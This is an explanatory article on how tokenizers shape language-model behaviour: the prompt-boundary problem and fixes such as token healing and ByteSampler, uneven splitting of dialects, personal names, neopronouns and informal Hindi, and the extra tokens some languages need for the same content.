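A model can miswrite a URL even when the correct continuation is obvious. In *The Art of Prompt Design*, Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) gave StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, a link that stopped after "http:". The model wrote a space where the two slashes should have started, which made the link invalid. When the prompt stopped after "http", without the colon, the model completed the link correctly.

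The difference arises because StableLM's tokenizer has a single token for "://", so it split web links in the training text as http|://. It splits a prompt ending in "http:" as http|: instead. The model has hardly ever seen "//" follow a separate colon in a link, so it has learned to expect something else.

The first failure was repeatable. In the notebook for *The Art of Prompt Design*, the model completed each version of the prompt five more times, with some randomness. Four of the five links were invalid when the prompt included the colon, and all five were valid when it didn't.

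This is called the prompt-boundary problem, and a small example from *SuperBPE* (2025) shows why it happens. Suppose a model learns from the strings AA, AB and BB, in equal numbers, and the vocabulary contains A, B and AB. The tokenizer splits the strings into A|A, AB and B|B. Half of the strings that start with A continue with B, but the token B never follows the token A, so a model prompted with A will predict another A every time.

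StableLM's vocabulary has 33 longer tokens that start with a colon, and a prompt that ends in a colon makes all of them less likely. Similarly, a prompt that ends in "http" makes the model less likely to write "https", because "https" has its own token. Many other endings carry the same risk, since Lundberg and Ribeiro found that about 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens are the beginning of some longer token.

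This problem is consistent with the finding that models can often recover words from unusual splits, because those experiments tested whether a model understands an unusual split in its input. Here the model has to produce an unusual split, which training has taught it not to do.

### Backing up one token

The simplest remedy is token healing, a feature of Guidance, an open-source library for controlling language models. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) set out its steps in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*:

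1. Split the prompt into tokens as usual.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Let the model choose the next token, but only from tokens that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue normally.

When the prompt ends in "http:", token healing removes the colon and requires the next token to start with a colon. The model can then generate "://" as a single token, as in its training text. The method also removes the bias against "https". In ten completions of the prompt that ended in "http", four links began with "https".

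Token healing fails when the right token starts before the last token of the prompt. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into Hello|,| wor|l, with the space in the third token. Token healing removes only the "l", but " world" is a single token that starts at the space. Because " wor" stays in the prompt, the model generates "l" again and eventually writes "worlwide".

Token healing also needs access to a model's token probabilities while the model writes, so people who use a company's chatbot through its website can't add it themselves. Guidance's *Token healing* page lists support only for models run through two software libraries, llama.cpp and Transformers.

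### Calculating probabilities for text instead of tokens

A more complete solution considers every token sequence that could produce the prompt. If P(s) is the total probability of all token sequences whose text begins with s, the probability that the next character is c is

P(c | s) = P(sc) / P(s),

where sc is the text s followed by c. In the example with A and B, P(A) is 2/3 and P(AB) is 1/3, so the probability of B after A is 1/2, as it should be. For "Hello, worl", Vieira and colleagues found that over 98% of the probability belonged to the sequence that ends in the token " world", so the next character is almost certainly "d".

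The number of sequences makes this difficult. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that considering them all for a 100-character prompt would mean processing about 2 × 10^30 tokens. Vieira and colleagues save time by following only the most probable sequences, which gives an approximate answer.

Hayase and colleagues developed a faster correction for BPE tokenizers, called ByteSampler. It ignores token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, such as http|:|//. It finds them by checking only pairs of neighbouring tokens, because a BPE sequence is possible whenever all its pairs are. Ignoring these sequences leaves just a few ways to split the text near the end of the prompt, since the tokenizer's rules determine the earlier splits. ByteSampler processed an average of 24.2 tokens per 100-character prompt, compared with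 23.5 without any correction.

The researchers tested the methods on 100,000 English documents. They cut each document off at a random character and had OLMo 2, a model with about a billion parameters, predict the next character.

| Method | Correct next character |
|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% |
| Back up one token (token healing) | 71.6% |
| Back up two tokens | 76.3% |
| Back up four tokens | 75.4% |
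| ByteSampler | 81.6% |

Backing up further doesn't always help. Hayase and colleagues suspect this is because the model often rebuilds the removed text from unusual tokens, which makes its next prediction worse. ByteSampler avoids this problem, but its shortcut doesn't work with Unigram or WordPiece, where a token sequence can be impossible even if every pair in it is possible.

### How often the problem matters

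Few people end a prompt at a random character, so that test exaggerates the effect on ordinary English prompts. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a complete word usually ends at a token boundary.

In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found more natural cases in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, in German compounds, and in computer code. Code is the most like a URL, because both contain runs of punctuation that tokenizers often merge. In most of the tokenizers they studied, more than half of the punctuation marks in code were followed by another character of the same token.

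The researchers gave models a text to repeat and the beginning of a copy. The copy stopped either between two tokens or at a natural break inside a token, such as the end of a word or a punctuation mark. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued the copy correctly.

| Text | Stops between tokens | Stops inside a token | Inside a token, with token healing | Inside a token, with ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
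| Chinese | 94% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| German | 89% | 16% | 83% | 100% |
| Code | 88% | 5% | 94% | 100% |

When the prompt ended inside a token, the model almost always failed to copy code correctly, even though the complete text was in the prompt. Typical errors included an extra space, as in StableLM's broken link, or a missing character. Either error would usually break a URL.

Larger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and so rule out the correct continuation more strongly. Varying the splits during training might help. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, randomly split some tokens that combine punctuation marks, but they published no test of the effect. Lundberg and Ribeiro expect such training to reduce the bias but not remove it.

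Chatbots mostly avoid the problem because a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the reply starts at a token boundary however the message ends. The risk is greater in code completion and in programs that write the start of an answer and let the model finish it. A program that fills in "https://" this way is safer if it uses token healing or lets the model write the whole link.

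A chatbot can still miscopy a long link because it has to get every token right. If it copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent, it would miscopy about 4% of 40-token links (1 − 0.999^40). These figures are only an illustration. Xu and colleagues tested the next few tokens after a break, not whole links, so their results don't give an error rate for copying URLs.

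## Are dialects and communities treated unevenly?

A community's writing can contain many spellings, names and words that were rare in the tokenizer's training corpus. This leads people to claim that tokenizers split the community's writing into more pieces, that models do worse on it, and that the splitting is why they do worse. Research on African American English supports the first two claims, although the difference in splitting is small. The third has much less support.

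### How much more do tokenizers split dialect text?

A tokenizer with a single token for "building" might split "buildin'" into build|in|'. To measure the combined effect of such spellings, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English. All seven tokenizers in the study, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3 and BERT, needed more tokens per word for the original tweets, by an average of 0.07.

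That is 7 extra tokens per 100 words. The gap between kinds of text can be much larger. Pinter and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer produced about 30 more tokens per 100 words for random tweets than for Wikipedia.

Elle also compared five dialects, using passages of Standard American English that a program had converted with grammatical rules. Appalachian, African American and Chicano English took more tokens than the standard text, in that order, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. The order was the same with all seven tokenizers, which span about seven years of development.

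These counts are for whole passages, so a dialect can have a lower token count just because the rules drop words. Rule-generated text may also use a dialect's features more often, or in different combinations, than its speakers do. The tweets are better evidence of how people write, but they cover only one dialect.

Elle points out that the ranking roughly follows the speakers' household incomes in the United States. This could easily be a coincidence, because the ranking covers only six varieties of English and Indian American households stand in for all speakers of Indian English.

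### Do models do worse on dialect text?

Elle gave eight models 1,200 questions on programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each in both Standard American English and African American English. The table shows the models' accuracy when they could reason step by step.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
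| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

Every model did worse in African American English, whether or not it could reason before answering. The gaps varied by subject. Qwen 8B, for example, did better on planning questions in African American English, with 74.7% correct compared with 68.9%.

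The comparison depends on the two versions of a question meaning the same thing. Elle checked this for the tweets and the rule-generated passages by comparing sentence embeddings. The average similarity was 0.92 for the tweets and above 0.98 for the passages, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. It did not check the reasoning questions, where a small change in wording can change the answer, so some of the accuracy gap could come from the rewriting.

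### Does the splitting cause the accuracy gap?

Elle tested this by giving nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the questions one character at a time, using the single-character tokens already in their vocabularies. This bypassed the tokenizer's usual splits, so the accuracy gap should have shrunk if those splits caused it. Instead, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

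The models' uncertainty about the next token was also higher for the African American English version in 93% of the question pairs, with both kinds of input. The paper reports in its introduction that character input narrowed this gap, but in its results section that the changes were inconsistent. A simple classifier could still use the models' hidden states to tell the two dialects apart, which is unsurprising when the letters are different.

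The main objection is that all nine models had been trained with their usual tokenizers. If a model learned "buildin'" poorly because the word was always split during training, spelling it out letter by letter afterwards won't correct that, because the model's parameters stay the same. Changing the input can show whether the splits cause problems when the model processes text, but it can't undo their effect on training.

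The test may also have missed a modest effect. A three-point gap on 1,200 questions is only 36 questions, so the gap can easily change by chance in a single model. Single-character input usually lowers accuracy on everything, which adds noise.

Other results from the same study count against splitting as the main cause. Elle altered the standard questions in other ways, such as deleting 15% of the characters at random. At that rate, more than half of all five-letter words lose at least one letter, which probably disrupts more tokens than the dialect does. These changes, and translation into other languages, lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for African American English.

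The other result comes from the five rule-generated dialects. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measures how badly a model predicts a text. The last column divides each dialect's perplexity by that of the matching standard text.

| Dialect | Tokens, compared with the standard text | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | More | 2.10 |
| African American | More | 3.13 |
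| Chicano | More | 1.46 |
| Indian | Fewer | 3.99 |
| Singaporean | Fewer | 4.92 |

The two dialects that took the fewest tokens were the hardest for models to predict. One of them, Singaporean English, took the fewest tokens of all six varieties, including standard English, so token counts alone would have missed the problem. The figures measure prediction rather than accuracy, and the rules used to produce the dialect sentences may have made some of them unnatural. Even so, the figures show that a dialect can be hard for a model to predict without being heavily split.

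Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up throughout training. Part of its evidence comes from gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for the same question in the two dialects had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated questions in Standard American English.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure is very sensitive to the form of a text. Capitalizing every other letter of the standard question lowered the similarity even further, to 0.29. Gradients also don't show the cause, since poor splits and a shortage of dialect text would both affect them.

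Elle also tested ten reward models, which developers use in later training to score a model's answers. Most had a slight preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the subject. They favoured the standard version of programming questions and the African American English version of planning questions.

A better test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers and compare their dialect gaps. Elle trained no models, but Wegmann and colleagues did, and they included dialect-transformed text in their tests. The models' average scores on meaning tasks barely depended on whether they trained the tokenizer on tweets or Wikipedia. So far, the likelier explanation for most of the gap is that models are trained on much less dialect text, though the tokenizer may add to it.

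### Whose names get their own token?

Personal names also vary between communities, and the differences in splitting are much larger for names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, sorted 3,757 US first names by the gender and racial group they were most associated with. They counted how often each name appeared in Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, and checked whether BERT had a token for it.

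| Group most associated with the name | Median appearances in Wikipedia | Names with their own BERT token |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 33% |
| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

The groups rank in the same order in both columns. The tokenizer seems to have reproduced an imbalance in the text rather than created one, as expected from a method based on frequency.

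Newer tokenizers have similar gaps. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* examined 7,469 fairly common first names from Florida voter records. Of the names associated with White people, 47.2% had their own token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 46.4% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 17.6% of Black names. The share was 49.8% for men's names and 25.7% for women's.

Some of this gap could arise because certain groups' names are longer or less common. After adjusting for both, the study found that the odds of being a single token were still only 0.42 times as high for a Black name as for a White name. But the study measured how common the names were among Florida voters, not in the text used to build the tokenizers. A name that thousands of Floridians share may be rare in books and on the web, so the remaining gap doesn't show that tokenizers disadvantage these names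 beyond what their training text would predict.

### Does splitting a name change how a model treats the person?

*What's in a Name?* (2020) describes how BERT's tokenizer splits "Tobey" into To|##bey and "Injuin" into In|##juin, so each name begins with the token for a common preposition. The paper suggests that BERT may have trouble telling the preposition from the piece of a name, but doesn't establish that this caused BERT's errors.

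An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of splitting names from the effects of race and gender. They gave a BERT model multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which the person's name should not matter. Across about 4.8 million versions of these questions, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to lead the model to choose it for each name. For Nichelle, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

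This gave each of 686 names a profile of 736 such rates. An and Rudinger divided the names by race, gender and number of tokens into groups of up to 30. They then tested whether they could predict which of two groups a name belonged to by applying a simple rule to its profile. If the model treated both groups alike, the predictions would be right about half the time.

For most pairs of groups, the rule was right nearly every time. It could separate Black women's names from White women's names when all of them were single tokens, so giving every name its own token would not have removed the bias. It could also separate names of the same race and gender that were split into different numbers of tokens. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

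The second finding doesn't prove that splitting matters, because An and Rudinger did not hold a name's frequency in the training text constant. Single-token names were generally more common than names with two or more tokens, which were about equally rare. Frequency therefore affects comparisons between two-token and three-token names less, but longer names may differ in other ways.

Rarity is a serious alternative explanation to splitting. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, found that a name's frequency directly affected models' predictions. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and found that models' representations of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next. They could not separate the effect of rarity from that of splitting, because a name's frequency was closely correlated with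 whether it was a single token (rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.84).

Two of their other results are less secure. The first was that rare names moved further from their starting embeddings, which they took as a sign that models had memorized a few contexts. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that analysis and, after fixing it, found no significant relationship. The second result was that BERT associated rarer minority names with unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. That correlation disappeared when they used a shorter list of words, and it was close to zero or slightly negative in GPT-2 and XLNet.

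*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* makes the most careful attempt to control for rarity. It compares 200 pairs of names, each with one name that is a single token and one that splits into two or three. The names in a pair come from the same racial and gender group, are similar in length, and are about equally common in the voter records. The paper uses half of the pairs to set up the measurement and reports results from the other half.

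The prompts described an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". At a middle layer, the study measured the probability of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking", and multiplied each probability by a weight between −5 and 5 for how favourable the adjective was. For patients, it reversed the signs, so a higher score meant more concern. The table shows how much higher the average score was for the single-token names.

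| Model | Fellowship | Job | Medical concern | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |

The gap was clear in Qwen, small in Llama and almost absent in Ministral, although all three split the same names. It also changed inside the models, and by the final output the average gaps for jobs and medical concern had reversed direction. Splitting a name therefore doesn't consistently lead to a worse judgement. The study had no data on how often each name appeared in each model's training data, so it does not establish that splitting caused the gap.

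### Neopronouns

Neopronouns such as "xe" are newer alternatives to "he" and "she". They require more of a model than names do, because it must use several related forms correctly, such as "xe" for the subject of a sentence and "xem" for the object. They are also rare in most text, so a tokenizer may split them and the model may have few examples to learn from.

*Tokenization Matters* (2023) examines ways to improve how models use the neopronoun "xe" and its other forms. It judges them mainly by grammatical measures, such as whether the model keeps using the same pronoun and chooses the right form. It also recommends deciding with the people affected how to balance these goals, and whether to accept some extra errors for more common groups in return. The results for "xe" may not apply to other neopronouns, which can have different forms and splits.

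Researchers can separate the effects of rarity and splitting by training two copies of a model on the same additional sentences containing the pronouns and giving only one copy whole tokens for them. Adding sentences alone would make the pronouns less rare but leave them just as split.

### Informal Hindi

Hindi speakers often use Latin letters in informal writing instead of Devanagari, the usual script. *Do Tokenizers Fail on Informal Hindi Expressions?* (Ravikiran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find slang and idioms in both scripts. One example is "raita failana" ("to mess things up").

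They used 4,906 sentences, half of which contained such an expression. A model had to mark exactly where the expression began and ended. All five models were trained for the task on Devanagari only.

| Model | Tokens per word, Devanagari | Tokens per word, Latin letters | F1, Devanagari | F1, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 1.39 | 2.84 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| IndicBERT | 1.52 | 2.26 | 0.525 | 0.039 |
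| XLM-R | 1.66 | 2.64 | 0.684 | 0.097 |
| mBERT | 2.19 | 2.90 | 0.656 | 0.074 |
| GPT-2 | 7.13 | 2.88 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

(The token counts cover only the words inside the expressions.)

Four of the five tokenizers split the Latin spellings more, and all the working models failed on them almost completely. But the amount of splitting can't explain a fall this large. IndicBERT used 2.26 tokens per word in Latin letters and scored 0.039, while mBERT used 2.19 in Devanagari and scored 0.656. The lack of Latin-script examples of the task in the models' training is probably a more important reason.

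MuRIL's earlier training included Hindi in a standardized Latin spelling, but people who write Hindi in Latin letters don't follow one standard. They may write "failana" where the standard form is "phailana", and the tokenizer splits the two spellings into different pieces.

GPT-2 scored zero in Devanagari, where its tokenizer breaks words almost into single characters, but the heavy splitting may not be the cause. The model also scored zero on the Latin spellings, which its tokenizer split far less. Other possible causes are that GPT-2 was trained mainly on English and that, unlike the other four models, it can't use later words when it labels a token.

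Ravikiran and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between how often a tokenizer kept an expression intact and the model's F1 score in Devanagari. However, the figures they publish for the five models give a correlation of only about 0.52, or about 0.27 without GPT-2. They also say their results apply to each model together with its tokenizer, because they did not retrain any model with a different tokenizer.

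Their test with typing errors in Devanagari also shows how misleading a single score can be. IndicBERT's score rose from 0.525 to a perfect 1.000 because the model had started marking almost entire sentences as slang. When the researchers scored each token separately, its F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.452.

### What follows for moderation?

A moderation system can fail a community by removing its harmless posts or by leaving up abuse aimed at its members. Ravikiran and colleagues list moderation among the tasks that could suffer when tokenizers break up informal expressions, but they tested only whether models could locate the expressions. Elle's accuracy results are for reasoning questions, and neither study reports an error rate for moderation.

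Bodapati et al. and Amba Hombaiah et al. measured the effect of tokenization on abusive text, with mixed results, but neither group compared posts from different communities.

Token counts are a poor guide to which communities a moderation system serves badly. By that measure, Singaporean English would look better served than Standard American English, although models found it much harder to predict. A platform would learn more by having people who know the dialect label a sample of posts, then comparing how often the system wrongly removes or keeps each community's posts.

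If the error rates differ, the platform could retrain the classifier on the same posts with a different tokenizer. This is practical for small encoders like the ones Wegmann and colleagues trained. A gap that stays the same with several tokenizers probably has another cause, such as too few examples of the dialect or labels from people who misread it.

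## Do some languages pay more for the same content?

Most languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The token premium measures the difference. It is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English version needs with the same tokenizer:

premium(L) = tokens(L) / tokens(English).

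At a premium of 3, a text that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes 3,000 in the other language. With a fixed price per token, the bill triples. A model that can take in 120,000 tokens at once can fit only as much content as 40,000 tokens of English. Replies also take about three times as long, because the model writes one token at a time.

### The first measurements

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compares how 17 tokenizers split translations of the same text. Some languages took up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Large gaps remained even with tokenizers deliberately trained for many languages. Models that read characters or bytes also had more than fourfold gaps, so splitting text into subwords can't be the only cause.

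*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined the cost of using ChatGPT in 22 languages. Telugu and Georgian took up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script for the same content. The speakers who paid most also tended to live in places where the service was already less affordable.

Higher token counts also left less room in the prompt for worked examples, which usually improved ChatGPT's performance. ChatGPT could process only 4,096 tokens at the time, and in a test of summarizing news, most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one example. Models now accept far longer inputs, so this limit mainly affects long documents and conversations.

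### Audits of newer tokenizers

Some languages now need far fewer extra tokens for the same content than they used to, but only with some tokenizers. For *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short texts about fixing Python programs into five languages.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
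| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

A Bengali speaker therefore needs 56% more tokens than an English speaker with GPT-4o, but about 350% more with the two open models. People often choose open models to avoid paying for each request, but Bengali speakers who do so would still face longer processing times and have less room for text.

Yoruba has the highest GPT-4o premium even though it uses the Latin alphabet. Its spelling uses many letters with accents or dots below them, which the tokenizer may rarely have seen in training. The Yoruba, Tamil and Arabic texts were machine translations that the researchers checked only for obvious errors, so their figures are less certain than those for Bengali and Hindi.

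The Bengali figure is probably too low for ordinary writing, because the researchers left code and error names in English. Among the shortest texts, the premium averaged 1.65 overall but 2.11 for those written mostly in Bengali script.

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) got similar results with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has official or carefully reviewed translations in hundreds of languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 1.69 for Bengali, 3.14 for Yoruba and 6.76 for Amharic. Câmara founded a company that develops language models for the same markets, but anyone can repeat the counts with public texts and tokenizers.

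Well-resourced languages other than English also take more tokens for the same content. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used professional translations of 1,997 sentences from English news.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
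| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

(OpenAI uses o200k for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Tekken is newer than the Mistral 7B tokenizer in the previous table.)

A French company's tokenizer has the lowest premium for French, and Chinese companies' tokenizers have the two lowest premiums for Chinese. With DeepSeek's tokenizer, the same content takes slightly fewer tokens in Chinese than in English.

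Serval also found that, for the Universal Declaration, regional and overseas languages of France took roughly 1.6 to 3.3 times as many tokens as English. Breton and Corsican took about twice as many. Tahitian was near the top of the range, partly because writers often use an apostrophe for one of its consonants, which splits words.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. This is the highest figure in any of these audits.

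A tokenizer with a low premium can still use many tokens, since it may also use many for English. Serval found a French premium of 1.45 for Claude Opus 5.5's tokenizer, lower than Llama 3's. But that tokenizer used about 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while the other six used 52,000 to 54,000.

### When tokens per word mislead

Two other audits compared fertility, the number of tokens per word, instead of total tokens. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, divided each language's fertility by that of English and called the result a premium. All 19 African languages in the main test had premiums above 1 with all 11 tokenizers. With o200k, the median premium was 1.88.

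Somide measured 2.75 tokens per word in Zulu and 1.22 in English, a ratio of about 2.26. Zulu would need 2.26 times as many tokens for the same content only if both languages used the same number of words, but Zulu puts into one word what English may spread over several. Suppose a ten-word English sentence becomes seven words in Zulu. The English version takes 10 × 1.22 = 12.2 tokens and the Zulu version takes 7 × 2.75 ≈ 19.3, about 1.6 times as many.

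Câmara's total counts with the same tokenizer suggest that the difference matters in practice.

| Language | Ratio of tokens per word (Somide) | Ratio of total tokens (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Igbo | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

Hausa is the cheapest of the seven languages and Zulu the second most expensive by the first measure, but Hausa costs more than Zulu by the second. Some of this difference must come from the two audits using different texts, but Somide's dollar estimates are probably too high for languages with long words and too low for those with many short ones.

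*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) has the same limitation. Averaged over six tokenizers, fertility (tokens per word) rose from 1.23 in English to 1.52 in French, 2.25 in Polish, 2.66 in Ukrainian and about 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. These figures are more useful for comparing tokenizers on one language. For example, Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen3's.

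### What the premium does to a bill

For short requests, the extra cost is small in absolute terms. Roy and colleagues estimated that, at GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, sending 1,000 of their short texts would cost 7 cents more in Bengali than in English and 18 cents more in Yoruba.

Long conversations can widen the gap because many programs resend the whole history with every message. Some companies also charge a higher rate for long inputs. Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles from $2 to $4 per million tokens once an input passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 English tokens per turn, with a French premium of 1.41 and no discount for repeated text. The French version reached the higher rate at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one (1.41 × 2).

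Training costs also rise, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Developers train on sequences of a fixed maximum length, so doubling the tokens mostly doubles the number of sequences. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates that doubling the tokens would quadruple the cost, from $105 million to $420 million for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, because attention compares every token with every other and its computation grows with the square of the length. This overestimates the increase because attention is only part of the computation and the maximum sequence length stays fixed.

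### Why some languages need more tokens

The premium depends on how many bytes a text takes up and how many of those bytes fit into each token:

premium(L) = [bytes(L) / bytes(English)] × [c(English) / c(L)],

where c is the average number of bytes per token. The first factor comes from the language and its script. The second depends mostly on the tokenizer.

A language's share of the tokenizer-training corpus strongly affects the second factor. Serval trained tokenizers that differed only in the mix of English and French in their training data. The French premium was about 1.8 with no French in the corpus and 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%.

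English has no inherent advantage in tokenization. With Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer built for Portuguese, Câmara found a Portuguese premium (Portuguese tokens divided by English tokens) of 0.64, so the English text took about 56% more tokens than the same content in Portuguese.

A smaller share of the training corpus may also explain why Ukrainian takes 18% more tokens per word than Polish. The two languages have similar grammar and similar numbers of speakers, but Ovcharov found 2.4 to 5.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian in three large public collections of training text. This evidence is indirect because the companies don't publish the corpora they train their tokenizers on.

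A bigger vocabulary helps only if it includes tokens for the language in question. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have about 128,000 tokens, but Llama's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces and DeepSeek's into eight. Gubler likewise found that how developers divide a vocabulary among languages matters more than its size.

Script affects both factors. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Hindi, Bengali or Burmese letter takes three. A byte-level tokenizer therefore has to learn merges to represent one Hindi letter as one token. GPT-2's tokenizer learned few of these merges. Gubler measured 1.7 bytes per token for Hindi, or little more than half a letter.

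These effects multiply in Shan. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, cite a figure of 3.94 bytes of Shan for every byte of English with the same content. A tokenizer with no merges for Shan would use one token per byte. If it fit 4.9 bytes of English into each token, as Yavuz and colleagues' tokenizer did, Shan would need 3.94 × 4.9 ≈ 19 times as many tokens as English. The reported premium of 19 is therefore about what we would expect from a tokenizer that has learned almost no merges for Shan.

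Writing a language in a different script can lower its premium. Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, has a much lower premium in Latin letters than in its traditional Tifinagh script, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*.

Pre-tokenizer rules add to the differences. Most tokenizers cut text at every space, so a language that uses many short words needs at least one token for each. In languages with long, complex words, few of those words are common enough to get their own token. One Inuktitut word, for example, means "They wanted to catch a walrus". In Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala, some rules cut between a letter and its vowel sign, as if the sign were punctuation. BPE can't merge the pieces across that cut, however much Hindi text it trains on.

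### Do the differences survive without competition for vocabulary?

In a multilingual tokenizer, every token for one language takes up vocabulary space that another could have used. Arnett and colleagues removed this competition by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on just one of 97 languages. In the main comparison, they gave every language the same vocabulary size and 300 megabytes of training text. They then counted the tokens each language needed for translations of the same sentences.

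The counts still varied widely, so a language can be at a disadvantage even with its own tokenizer if that tokenizer has the same settings as those for other languages.

The researchers next changed one possible cause at a time:

| Change | Effect on differences between languages |
|---|---|
| More text for languages that need more bytes | No measurable effect on token counts |
| Translations of the same text as training data (seven languages) | Counts changed by only about 1% |
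| A larger vocabulary for every language | Fewer tokens overall, but about the same spread |
| A different vocabulary size for each language | Variance about 85% lower |
| Tokens that can cross spaces | Fewer tokens and a smaller spread |

The last two rows show that vocabulary size and the rule about spaces are causes, since changing them changed the result. The differences that remained after both changes were related to how long a text is in each language and how many bytes its characters take.

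Ahia and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. They trained tokenizers on matching text in one language per script but could not get equal token counts across the languages, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The training corpus may still matter. Arnett and colleagues used the same amount of text for every language, whereas the amounts used to train commercial tokenizers differ enormously. Bengali's premium is 1.56 with GPT-4o and 4.5 with Qwen2.5. Its script and grammar are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the developers' choices.

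### Do models do worse in languages with more tokens?

Lundin and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on five subjects, including geography and law, in 16 African languages. Average accuracy across all the models was about 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English.

For ten models, they plotted accuracy in each subject against the tokenizer's fertility in each language and fitted a straight line. All 50 lines sloped downwards, so higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

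The agreement among all fifty lines is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because every line used the same languages, and the ten lines for each subject also used the same questions. A few languages with high fertility and poor results could tilt all fifty lines in the same direction.

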